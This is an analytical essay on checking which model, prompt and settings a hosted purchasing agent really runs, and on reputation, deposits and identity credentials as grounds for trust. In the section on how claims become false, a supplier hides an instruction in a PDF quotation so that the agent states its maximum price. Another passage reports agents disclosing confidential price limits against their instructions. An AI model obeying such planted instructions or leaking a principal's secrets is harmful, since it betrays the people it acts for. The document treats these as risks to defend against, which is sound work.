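# Reputation and verifiable execution: how to tell whether an agent runs the code its operator claims

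## What an operator claims about a hosted agent

A hosted agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user but runs on another company's computers. The user sends instructions and gets back answers or finished work, such as an email to a supplier or a completed order. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The user sees none of this. The company may say which model it runs and what instructions it gives the model, and the user can either trust the company, usually because of its reputation, or look for a way to check. Methods for checking, known as verifiable execution, are meant to let an outsider establish which program, with which settings, produced a given result.

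Suppose a twelve-person firm that makes garden gates needs 2,000 steel hinges and will pay up to $5.00 each. It hires a hosted purchasing agent to write to suppliers, negotiate and place the order. The agent's operator makes three claims. The first is that the agent runs Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. The second is that the agent follows a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) that the operator publishes on its website. The third is that the agent never reveals a customer's price limit to suppliers.

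The firm is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf a delegate acts, and the agent is the delegate. The company is the operator, which runs the agent and can change what it runs. Each supplier is a counterparty, a third party that deals with the delegate. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses almost the same roles and stresses that a counterparty may probe, flatter or invent urgency to get information out of the agent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports a similar arrangement at Walmart, which uses negotiating agents from the company Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

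Even if the firm gets its hinges, it has reason to care which program does the haggling, because it can't fully judge the result from the price. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classifies tasks by how hard it is to check the outcome. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so it hardly matters who or what wrote it. A negotiated price is harder to check. If the agent comes back with hinges at $4.90, the firm can see that this is under its $5.00 limit, but not whether a better negotiator would have got $4.30 or whether the supplier had found out the limit.

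### What "the code" includes

The operator has named a model and a prompt, but a working agent has more parts, and the operator can change any of them without changing the name on the website. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a public model name refers to a configuration that the service assembles when it receives a request. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days without the model's name ever changing.

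The weights are the billions of numbers that training produced. A smaller model under the same name would still write polite emails about hinges, and the firm might not notice. For *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel marketplaces. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus paid $2.45 less than Haiku for the same item, in a market where the median price was $12, but participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. This was a small pilot among colleagues. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 simulated supply negotiations between models and found a worse hazard with the weakest class of models, which accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases. The strongest class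 accepted none.

Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each of a model's weights. Cutting it from 16 bits to 4, a form of quantisation, saves memory and time, and many engineers think it does almost no harm. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested this on several models, including Gemma-4-31B, in simulated customer service for a telecoms company. Gemma's success rate barely moved, from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool outside its list rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The success rate didn't reflect these extra errors because the benchmark allows up to ten failed calls per conversation. In eight of the ten combinations of model and task, the error rate did not change significantly, so a hinge-buying agent running at 4 bits might work perfectly well, but the name "Gemma-4-31B" isn't enough to establish whether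 it does.

An agent's output also depends on the inference software, which turns the model's weights into text. In August 2025 Anthropic deployed code meant to improve how Claude selects each word fragment, and the change triggered a dormant compiler bug, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Another of the three faults put a Thai greeting in the middle of some answers to English questions.

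Sampling settings govern how that software picks the next word from the probabilities the model computes. At a low "temperature" it nearly always picks the most likely word, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely words more often. A purchasing agent that reliably opens at $3.80 might sometimes open at $4.50 if its temperature were raised. Operators usually choose such settings without documenting them, according to *API-TAIL* (2026). How much a model reasons before it answers is also a setting. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, from high to medium to shorten response times. Users found the agent less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change about a month later, as it explains in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

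Changing one line of a system prompt can change how an agent behaves. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, the prompt for a buyer agent includes the instruction "Never reveal reservation_price". If the operator deletes that line, the same model has no instruction to keep its $5.00 limit secret. Edits that look harmless can matter too. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt asking for shorter messages. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader test then showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line after four days. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the prompt's setting for the agent's patience accounted for 90% of the variation that their design produced in how the two sides split the gains. For a purchasing agent, a small edit to the prompt could therefore affect the outcome more than a change of model.

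Tools are the programs that the model can call, such as a catalogue search, an email account or an order form. If the operator swaps the search tool for one that lists only suppliers who pay the operator a commission, the hinges cost more even though the weights and the prompt stay exactly as published. Memory is what the agent keeps between exchanges. Between 26 March and 10 April 2026, a bug made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. By Thursday, a purchasing agent with that fault could have lost its reasons for turning down a price of $4.60 on Tuesday.

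Finally, an agent may rely on other companies' models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agents, most of which run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families; 23 are fully closed source. A product's name can hide whose model it uses. The software company Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026, and an employee then confirmed that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Kimi's developers added, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, that Cursor accessed the model through a platform run by another company, Fireworks AI. The operator of the purchasing agent might likewise use another company's model to translate messages for a Polish supplier. That company would then receive the text of the negotiation, and it could change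 its model without telling the operator or the gate makers.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, write the claim behind a hosted model as

$$C = (m, \nu, q, \phi, \mathcal{E}),$$

where $m$ is the model family, $\nu$ the version, $q$ the precision, $\phi$ the sampling and serving settings, and $\mathcal{E}$ the behaviour of the interface, such as the format of tool calls. An agent needs further entries for its prompt, tools, memory and outside models. Measured against that list, the operator in the example has said rather little. It has filled in the model and the prompt and left most of the rest blank.

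### Four questions

"Is this the agent I paid for?" runs several questions together, and evidence on one of them can leave the others wide open.

One claim concerns who operates the agent. The firm wants to know that the service it is talking to belongs to the company it signed with. A supplier wants to know whether there is a real firm behind the agent and whether that firm authorised it to order 2,000 hinges. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes such delegated authority from the identity of the model, of the configured agent and of the running process, because a credential for one of these does not prove any of the others.

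An operator's claim about what is loaded covers the weights, prompt and software on its machine. Even a well-known and honest company can load the wrong file.

An execution claim is a statement that a named program, model and configuration produced a given output. It goes further than a claim that the model is loaded, because an operator could truthfully say that it has Gemma-4-31B loaded on one machine while a cheaper model on another writes the firm's email to the hinge supplier.

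An operator may also claim that the agent will behave as the principal wants, as in the promise never to reveal the limit. This is a prediction about the agent's conduct, so no list of components includes it. The published prompt can tell the model to keep the limit secret, but the model may not comply. Li and Shi give the example of an agent selling a used car under orders not to disclose the owner's minimum. When the buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, the agent replies that the seller would go as low as $12,000. In Project Deal, an agent shopping for a bicycle announced in its opening post that it had up to $100 to spend.

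An agent can also reveal the limit while following every instruction. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a model shop for headphones on behalf of customers whose true limits ranged from $50 to $500. A second model read the conversation with the seller and guessed the limit. When the shopping agent had a confidential dollar figure, the guess rose by only about $21 for each $100 increase in the true limit. When it had only a description of the customer, the guess rose by about $100. The agent revealed the limit by shopping as such a customer would. The gate makers have given their agent a number, so they are closer to the safer case, unless they have also told it about their business.

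### How a claim comes to be false

Sometimes the operator is honestly mistaken. Anthropic, for example, had trouble detecting the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 internally. Three separate changes affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. The company's own use and tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the memory bug had passed human and automated code review. An operator in this position is as misinformed as its customers, so they can't learn the truth by asking it.

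Cost-cutting is all the more tempting because it need not affect every request. An operator can send a fraction $\rho$ of the traffic to a cheaper model and bill for the advertised one, as *API-TAIL* describes. If the substitute costs a fifth as much to run and handles a tenth of the requests, the operator saves 8% of its computing bill, and nine customers in ten notice nothing wrong on any given day. Serving a different model from the one advertised, or an altered version of it, is called model substitution. It seems to be common, though the evidence is indirect. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. That figure doesn't distinguish cost-cutting from error, since some of those operators may have quantised the model in the honest belief that it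 made no difference.

An operator who deceives deliberately wants the principal to believe something false, and may work to maintain that belief. US prosecutors allege an extreme case in the Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged in Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. The shopping app nate claimed to complete online purchases with AI, but they allege that its automation rate was effectively zero, that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand, and that its CEO hid this from investors and most employees. An operator may also want to hide a malicious change to the agent's behaviour, which Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, distinguish from altering a model to save money. For example, an operator colluding with a hinge supplier could retrain the agent to settle just below the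 customer's limit, and would have a strong reason to make the altered agent look normal under test.

The last possibility is that an outsider compromises the agent. Otsuka and colleagues note that an attacker can tamper with an agent's prompt, steal its credentials or abuse its tools without touching the underlying model. If an intruder logs in with a stolen password and rewrites the purchasing agent's prompt, the operator's claim about the prompt becomes false even though the operator is honest. More subtly, a supplier could hide an instruction in a PDF quotation to make the agent state its maximum price. If the agent obeys, the operator's claims about the model and prompt remain true, and only its promise about the agent's conduct is broken. Concern for its reputation gives an operator a reason not to cheat, but it doesn't prevent intrusions or bugs.

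### Hashes, signatures and nonces

Nearly every attempt to check such claims uses three small tools from cryptography. The first is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file or message that changes if the content changes. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "hello" gives a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. The same function works on a file of many gigabytes, so the gate makers could hash the published prompt, or the downloadable weights, and compare the result with a value from the operator. Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, identifies each saved version by its hash, and Ristea and Mavroudis observe that this makes the reference stable in a way that a model name is not.

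A digital signature ties a message to whoever holds a secret key. In a small example of the RSA scheme, the operator publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign the message "4", it raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it with the published numbers by cubing 16, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message. If someone changes the message to "5", the check fails. Anyone could work out the secret 7 from numbers this small, so real keys run to hundreds of digits, and in practice the signer signs a hash of the message. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests in this general way, and a website can use the published key to confirm where a request came from. It is the only one of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues that does so.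 A valid signature shows that the holder of the key made a statement, but not that the statement is true.

A nonce is a fresh random number that stops old answers being reused. The firm asks the operator which prompt the agent is running and sends the number 7302915, which the operator must include in its signed answer. A copy of last month's answer would contain last month's number, so the firm could reject it. Wu and colleagues note that the operator cannot prepare its exact answer in advance but can still recognise the question as a test when it arrives.

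The firm sends a nonce, and the operator returns a signed message containing the nonce and the hash of its prompt. The firm then knows that the holder of the operator's key made this statement after receiving the nonce, and that the hash matches the published prompt. But the operator could have computed the hash from the file on its website while running a different prompt, which is why remote attestation leaves the measuring to the machine's own hardware or firmware.

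## Reputation as a reason to trust a delegate

The gate makers can't see what their purchasing agent runs, so they will probably rely on its operator's reputation, which is the public record of the operator's past conduct, such as reviews, complaints, news stories and years in business. Trust is a principal's willingness to rely on someone for a particular task. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar distinction, treating reputation as an agent's public, checkable history and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets according to the task. The firm might let a well-reviewed operator place a $10,000 order for hinges but refuse it the company's bank password.

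Reputation also differs from liability, which is a legal duty to pay for harm. Liability can bind an unknown company, as long as the victim can find it and prove the case. A licence is permission from an authority, which usually requires an exam and can withdraw the permission later. People who hire a human delegate tend to combine whichever of these they can get. Someone who needs a lawyer asks friends for a name and can check with the licensing body that the person may practise. An American investor can look up past complaints against a stockbroker in BrokerCheck, a free public register. Homeowners ask a builder for the addresses of earlier jobs and visit them.

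Courts may matter less than one would expect. Stewart Macaulay's 1963 study of business contracts found that companies very rarely relied on formal contracts or legal threats in dealing with each other, and that they kept their agreements mainly for fear of losing future orders. Klein and Leffler (1981) cite the study in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* but call its evidence sketchy.

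With a hosted agent, the gate makers have less evidence. They know the brand and have a contract, though the contract may well let the operator change the service without telling them. They can read what the operator publishes about the model and its testing. They can also ask for a security audit report, often a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines such things as which employees can log in to the servers. A good audit makes it less likely that an intruder will rewrite the agent's prompt, but it doesn't normally establish which model wrote Tuesday's email to the hinge supplier. The published documentation is again the operator's word, which is worth something only if the operator would lose by lying.

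### When honesty pays

Suppose the operator earns $m$ a month from honest service. It can earn $g$ more in a month by cheating, for instance by quietly serving a smaller model. Customers find out with probability $q$, and if they do, they all leave for good. The operator values a dollar next month at $d$ dollars today, with $d$ between 0 and 1. A company that is short of cash or expects to close soon has a low $d$.

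An honest operator's business is then worth

$$V = m + dm + d^2m + \dots = \frac{m}{1-d}.$$

If it stays honest this month, it gets $m$ now and keeps a business worth $dV$ in today's money. If it cheats, it gets $m + g$ now but keeps the business only with probability $1-q$. Honesty pays if the expected loss of future business is at least as large as the gain, that is, if $dqV \ge g$. Putting in the value of $V$ gives

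$$q \ge \frac{g(1-d)}{dm}.$$

An operator that plans to cheat every month faces the same threshold.

Let $m$ be 10 and $g$ be 5, in thousands of dollars. With $d = 0.95$, the future business is worth 190, so a 2.6% monthly chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating for a gain of 5. With $d = 0.5$, the future business is worth only 10, and the chance has to reach 50%. A patient operator with steady profits can therefore be worth trusting even if its customers rarely detect cheating.

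The idea behind this condition comes from Klein and Leffler, though their model is more detailed. They assumed that all customers learn of any cheating by the next period, so $q$ is 1, and found that this alone doesn't prevent cheating. In a perfectly competitive market the price falls to the cost of production, so $m$ is zero and a company that loses every customer loses nothing. It will cheat, customers will expect it to, and nobody will pay for high quality. To prevent this, the price must be far enough above cost that the future profits outweigh the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler found an early form of this idea in Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because of the precious metals in their care.

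This should worry anyone who chooses the cheapest host of an open-weight model. If $m$ falls from 10 to 1 and nothing else changes, the threshold rises from 2.6% to 26%. At $m = 0.2$ it exceeds 100%, so the operator gains by cheating even if it is certain to be caught.

The operator can also cheat on a smaller scale. If it diverts only a tenth of its traffic to the cheaper model, $g$ drops to 0.5 and the threshold to 0.26%. Honesty is still more profitable if the chance of discovery also falls to a tenth of its earlier value. But the chance may fall further, because a few poor answers can be hard to tell from the agent's ordinary mistakes. Small-scale cheating can then be profitable even when diverting all the traffic would not be.

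All of this supposes that customers reward a good name. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports the first randomised field experiment on the question. A dealer in vintage postcards with more than 2,000 points of net positive feedback on eBay made up 200 matched pairs of lots. The dealer offered one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under the established name and the other under one of seven new names. After two pairs were dropped because of a pricing mistake, the established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names 56%, and buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more to the established name. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from just below zero to about 18%, but the design is unusually clean because the same person described, packed and posted everything.

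A second experiment, on 35 more pairs, gave the theory less support. The researchers gave some of the new names one or two bad reviews saying that goods had not matched their description, and found no effect on what buyers would pay. Perhaps buyers didn't read the reviews. If customers overlook complaints, an operator can stay in business after being caught, and the condition above, which assumes that every customer leaves, overstates the protection reputation gives.

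### Cheating that nobody notices

Klein and Leffler had in mind goods like a quiet appliance motor, whose quality the buyer discovers by using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), pointed out that customers can never judge some qualities of a service through normal use. Their example was appendix removal. The patient feels better afterwards but can't tell whether the appendix was diseased. They called these "credence" qualities because the customer has to take them on faith.

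The price that a purchasing agent negotiates belongs in this class. Judging by the fairness ratings in Anthropic's trading experiment, customers' reviews would barely reveal that an operator had switched to a weaker model. For this sort of cheating, $q$ may be close to zero as long as discovery depends on customers.

A defender of reputation can answer that it needn't depend on them. A threshold of 2.6% a month is low, and an employee may talk or a competitor may run tests. Cursor's use of a Chinese model came out, as did the mismatched Llama services. I think this is largely right for big operators that many people watch, but it makes reputation depend on somebody's ability to check, which varies greatly with the test and the kind of substitution.

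Customers also have to tell cheating from honest trouble. An angry customer might have taken the Claude Code bugs for deliberate cheating. Suppose customers wrongly accuse an honest operator with probability $f$ each month and leave, as they would leave a cheat. The condition becomes

$$q \ge f + \frac{g(1-d+df)}{dm}.$$

For the patient operator, a false-alarm rate of 1% raises the threshold from 2.6% to 4.1%. If customers accuse honest and dishonest operators equally often, an operator earns nothing extra by being honest.

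### Cheap new identities

In a footnote, Klein and Leffler assume that a company caught cheating can't return to the same industry under a new name. But an eBay seller with bad reviews can register again and start from zero. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If new names are free, cheats will abandon their old ones, so a market has to treat every newcomer with some suspicion. That suspicion also harms honest newcomers, which is the social cost in the title.

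In the honesty condition, a cheat who can start again under a new name loses only the difference between an established operator's income and a newcomer's. If our operator earns 10 a month under its old name and would earn 9 under a new one, it risks losing 1 a month instead of 10. This raises the threshold from 2.6% to 26%, or higher if income under the new name soon catches up. The 8.1% gap on eBay suggests that the penalty for starting again can be fairly small.

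Friedman and Resnick considered entry fees, and also identifiers that a person can obtain only once per market. A large AI company already has something similar, because it can't easily abandon its offices, staff and contracts when it changes its name. Checks of legal identity can tie a smaller operator's record to a registered company. The problem is worst where nobody makes such checks. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect companies' agents to deal increasingly with unknown counterparties, some of them on the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents.

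ERC-8004, one attempt to give such agents a reputation, is already in use. It is a standard for listing and reviewing agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected its records on three blockchains from its launch in January 2026 until mid-May. They found more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 reviews. Between 98.7% and 100% of the reviews, depending on the blockchain, included no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

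The standard forbids owners to review their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. Using many false identities in this way is called a Sybil attack. Xiong and colleagues traced where reviewers' accounts got their first money and flagged groups with a common source, which together included 59% to 91% of reviewers. Shared funding is indirect evidence, and some of these reviewers may be innocent, but many of the groups also moved from agent to agent leaving the same scores and labels. Without the flagged reviews, 87% of the rated agents on the Base blockchain had no reviews left.

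Fraud was also very cheap. One top rating, costing about a quarter of a cent on Base, lifted the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. The software doesn't limit ratings to that scale, so a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought the most-reviewed agent's average, 99.9 over 1,552 reviews, down to zero. An agent's identity is also a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer can acquire its reputation without doing any of the work.

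Most of these faults have known remedies, such as taking the median rating or counting only reviews that come with proof of payment, so a defender of reputation could fairly blame ERC-8004's implementation. But ERC-8004 was the live system, and a purchasing agent that consulted it in May would have learned very little about a supplier's agent.

### Bigger jobs, bigger temptations

A good reputation brings in larger jobs, and with them more to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, build a mathematical model around this double effect. Their agent can serve its customers honestly, or take part of the money in its care and start again with a damaged record or a new name. If $v$ is the money passing through its hands in a period, $\theta$ the share it could take, $f$ now its fee per dollar, $s$ the deposit per dollar that it would forfeit, and $k$ the fixed cost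 of starting again, then theft beats one period of honest work by roughly

$$(\theta - f - s)v - k.$$

This leaves out the effort of good service and the cost of tying up the deposit.

The gate makers' agent might hold the $10,000 for the hinges, charge a 2% fee, be able to steal half the money, and need $1,000 to start again under another name. If it has posted no deposit, stealing would earn it $3,800 more than honest work. On a $1,000 order, stealing would leave it $520 worse off than honest work, because starting again would still cost $1,000. An agent could therefore behave perfectly on small orders and steal from the first large one. These figures leave out the future business a thief gives up, so stealing from the $10,000 order is profitable overall only if that business is worth less than $3,800.

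A deposit of 40 cents per dollar turns the gain of $3,800 into a loss of $200. Gatta and colleagues also find that deposits make honest work more expensive and so may reduce the effort an honest agent puts in. Somebody also has to establish that the agent cheated before anyone can take the deposit, which is easy enough when $5,000 disappears but much harder when the operator has used a cheaper model.

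Klein and Leffler's remedy was to pay the operator more, which raises the value of its future business. But customers don't know $g$ or $d$, so they can't tell whether 10% extra is enough, or whether the operator is about to run out of money and no longer cares about next year. A simpler precaution is to limit the size of the job. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a reputation score doesn't itself limit losses, so a buyer's agent that turns scores directly into payments may risk any amount. The gate makers could order 100 hinges before they order 2,000, although the example above shows why success with the small order is only modest evidence about the large one.

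### A new agent behind the same name

Past conduct predicts future conduct to some degree. Resnick and colleagues report that, among eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive reviews, 0.71% of sales by those with a clean record led to a neutral or negative review, compared with 2.50% of sales by those with one earlier complaint. The second figure is based on only 7 such reviews in 280 sales, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

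Theory gives reason to doubt that a good reputation lasts, though. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004), Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson consider a company whose customers think it might be the rare kind that never cheats, but who see only noisy signs of what it does. A self-interested company can profit for a long time by acting like the kind that never cheats. But once customers are almost convinced, one bad month hardly changes their minds, so the company can get away with cheating a little. The lapses add up, and customers eventually work out that the company is self-interested.

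A reputation may take longer to disappear than most software companies last. The theorem also allows for good behaviour after the reputation has gone, since a company that everyone knows to be selfish may still lose more by cheating than it gains. And customers can become unsure about a company again, for instance when it changes hands, which gives the new owners a reason to prove themselves.

A lawyer's knowledge and habits change slowly, so ten years of good work are evidence of how they will work next week. With software, a more immediate problem is that an operator can replace the whole model overnight and keep the name and five-star average, so the reviews describe a program that no longer runs. OpenAI's four-day update to GPT-4o showed this on a small scale.

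If a reputation belongs to the operator rather than the model, it seems to be better evidence of honesty than of skill. An operator that has tested its updates carefully for years will probably test the next one. Its clean record is some evidence that next week's model will be the advertised one, but not that it will bargain as well as last week's. Reviewers could instead attach their ratings to a hash of the exact version, but then every update would begin with no reviews, like a new seller on eBay, and the hash alone wouldn't prove which version was running.

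An agent can also inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as Tomašev and colleagues warn. Suppose a purchasing agent succeeds in 95% of routine reorders and 40% of difficult negotiations. If it accepts 19 reorders for every negotiation, its overall success rate is 92%, which would mislead a customer who needs a negotiator. Human contractors can choose easy jobs too, but a software agent can complete thousands of them in a day at almost no cost.

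### Reputation systems for agents

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose keeping a separate record, or "card", for each type of task, so that easy work doesn't earn an agent a reputation for harder work. Each entry also shows how strictly someone checked the work, from an automated scan up to a hostile review by experts. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate under automated tests. A newer agent has done only 50 debugging tasks, but it has also done 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85% of those successful. A customer needs an audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent, but the separate cards favour the second because debugging doesn't count towards auditing and expert review counts for more than an automated scan.

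The principle is sensible, but it leaves less evidence for each decision. An agent that scores 85% over 30 audits might have a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 94%. New agents would have no card for most kinds of work, and Chishti and colleagues suggest that these agents put up larger deposits or begin with trial tasks. They leave open how to measure the strictness of a check and how to stop agents and reviewers from conspiring. Their design is conceptual, and they have not tested it.

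The framework from Tomašev and colleagues is broader and equally untested. It describes three ways to keep a record. A permanent ledger could store the outcome of every task, though agents could pad this record more easily than the others by doing easy work. Agents could instead collect signed credentials for particular skills, such as legal translation, from organisations that others already trust. The third option is a score based on how an agent works, including how clearly it explains its reasoning and whether it follows safety rules. An agent with a thin record would face spending limits and compulsory supervision, which would loosen as the record grew.

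They would also have the agent put money in escrow before it starts. If the customer disputes the result in time, a panel decides who gets the money. If an error comes to light after the deadline, the agent keeps the money but its score still falls. This last rule might help the gate makers most, because they could easily learn months later that a neighbour had paid $4.30 for the same hinges. They would still have to show that the agent was at fault and that the neighbour hadn't got the lower price by being a better customer.

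*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the most tested proposal, ignores reviews and bases ratings on payments. Suppose the gate makers have paid $4 to a translation service. Another customer has paid $8 to the same service and $8 to a catalogue-search service that the gate makers have never used. In the simplest version, the search service gets a rating of $4, the smallest payment in the chain that connects it to the gate makers. A fraudster can invent a customer who pays the fraudster's own search service a million dollars, because the fraudster keeps the money. But if this invented customer has paid the translation service only $1, it adds at most $1 to the rating. To raise the rating further, the fraudster has to spend money at a business that someone else owns.

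Ramji and colleagues tested three versions on records of 66 million small payments by software agents, worth $6.1 million in total, and simulated attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see. Under the most resistant version, putting a fake service at the top of every buyer's list cost $8,259, or 20% of what those buyers had spent. Under a common method that counts shared customers, the same attack cost $358. The two methods were about equally good at predicting which new service a buyer would try next, ranking the right one first about 23% of the time.

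These results against fake accounts are encouraging, but they leave some gaps. An attacker could reach the top of the biggest buyer's list for $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending, and a new service stays unrated until a customer with the right connections pays it. The security proof also assumes that no honest customer has paid the attacker's service, so it doesn't cover an operator that earns real customers first and starts cheating later. Above all, the test measured whether the ratings predicted buyers' choices, not whether those choices were good. If an operator switches to a cheaper model and nobody notices, the payments continue and its rating keeps rising.

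## Verifying who operates an agent

Ratings, deposits and lawsuits must each be tied to a person or company, which for a hosted agent is usually its operator. Operator identity means the legal person, normally a registered company, that runs the agent. Suppose a company called Tallow Ltd operates the purchasing agent. A hinge supplier receives an email from "Tallow's purchasing agent, on behalf of a maker of garden gates" and wants to know whether it really came from Tallow's agent.

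It is easy to mistake a valid signature for proof of who operates an agent. A stranger can register a web domain one letter away from Tallow's, get a free certificate for it in minutes and sign every email correctly. The signatures prove that the sender controls that domain and key, but Tallow has nothing to do with the emails, the gate makers have ordered nothing, and the sender could be running any program.

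An agent can also have real authority to act for a customer even if the operator's name, the email account and the advertised model are all fake. For example, the stranger's copy of Tallow's website may fool the gate makers into signing up and giving permission to order 2,000 hinges.

The identity of the software is also a separate matter. Anyone can download Gemma-4-31B, and Tallow publishes its prompt, so the stranger could run exactly the advertised program. If the real Tallow wrote to the supplier using a cheaper model and an expired key, a week after the gate makers cancelled, only the operator's identity would be genuine.

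### A full check, link by link

A supplier can check the operator and its authority through a chain of signed statements, though somebody can lie or make a mistake at any link.

The chain starts when an identity checker looks Tallow up in the company register, confirms its address, and makes sure that the employee who applied may act for it. Tallow could send forged documents, and the checker could be careless. Even a correct check can mislead, because company names aren't unique. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll incorporated Stripe, Inc. in Kentucky, a separate business from the payments company Stripe, and obtained a certificate in that name. A Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that belongs to only one company, avoids this confusion. According to *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026), GLEIF, the foundation that oversees these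 codes, is one of several organisations now working on verifiable trust for agents.

Next, a certificate authority signs a certificate, a short file containing Tallow's name, its public key and an expiry date. The supplier can check the signature only with the authority's public key, which it must already trust. This makes the authority a root of trust, a party that a verifier must trust without proof for the other checks to count. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Tallow can also undermine its own certificate by leaving its secret key where a thief can copy it.

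Tallow then uses its key to sign a statement that agent 17 belongs to it and has a particular public key. The supplier has to trust Tallow, which might sign such a statement for an agent that another company runs. The agent's own key also needs protection. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) would bar the language model from seeing its agent's credentials, so that a hidden instruction in a supplier's quotation can't make the model reveal them.

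The gate makers have to grant the agent authority, usually through the OAuth 2.0 standard. They log in to a server and approve a list of permissions, and the server gives the agent a token to show to others. They may approve too much, or an employee with no right to order hinges may click "allow". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, that people who receive too many such requests start approving them without thinking.

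The wording of the grant can also reveal the agent's negotiating limit. If it allows $10,000 for 2,000 hinges, the supplier can work out the limit of $5.00 per hinge that the agent is supposed to keep secret. The gate makers could write in a higher ceiling, which weakens the protection, or have the server confirm only that a particular order is within the limit.

When the order arrives, the supplier checks the signatures on the certificate, the agent's statement, the grant and the order itself. It also has to check that nothing has expired, that the grant covers this order, and that the names and keys match across the documents. Without this last check, the supplier could accept a grant meant for a different agent because all the signatures are valid. A nonce in the order stops a thief from resending a copy.

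The chain gets longer if agent 17 hires another agent, for example to arrange delivery. Otsuka and colleagues say each such step must narrow the permissions, so the delivery agent might be allowed to book a lorry but not to buy more hinges. They found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several steps. OAuth handles one step well. However, Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that existing methods assume a single trust domain and only a few steps, whereas agents pass work between companies.

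Finally, the supplier checks a revocation list, which contains credentials that issuers cancelled early. Suppose Tallow discovers at 10:00 that somebody has stolen agent 17's key, and reports it at once. A supplier that downloads the list every midnight will accept the thief's orders for another 14 hours. Instead of revocation, Kasselman and colleagues prefer credentials that expire quickly and renew automatically. A thief can use a stolen one-hour credential for at most an hour, unless the thief can also renew it.

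If every link holds, the supplier knows that Tallow's agent sent an order that the gate makers had permitted, but not which model wrote it.

### What current schemes prove

Most agents have much weaker credentials than this. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated their agents as having separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. An API key is essentially a long password for software, and NIST points out that it doesn't prove identity because anyone who obtains it can use it. In *Agent Identity Framework*, Sharif (2026) surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents through the commonly used Model Context Protocol, and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic check of identity. Sharif has an interest in this result because he or she also proposes a security add-on for the protocol, but even a large error would leave most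 servers without one.

Signed agent descriptions are the simplest improvement. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), each agent publishes an "Agent Card", a file that lists its abilities and how to log in to it (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026, *Who Governs the Machine?*). A signature ties the card to the holder of a key, but the agent may still lack abilities listed on the card. A2A leaves identity and permission to other protocols.

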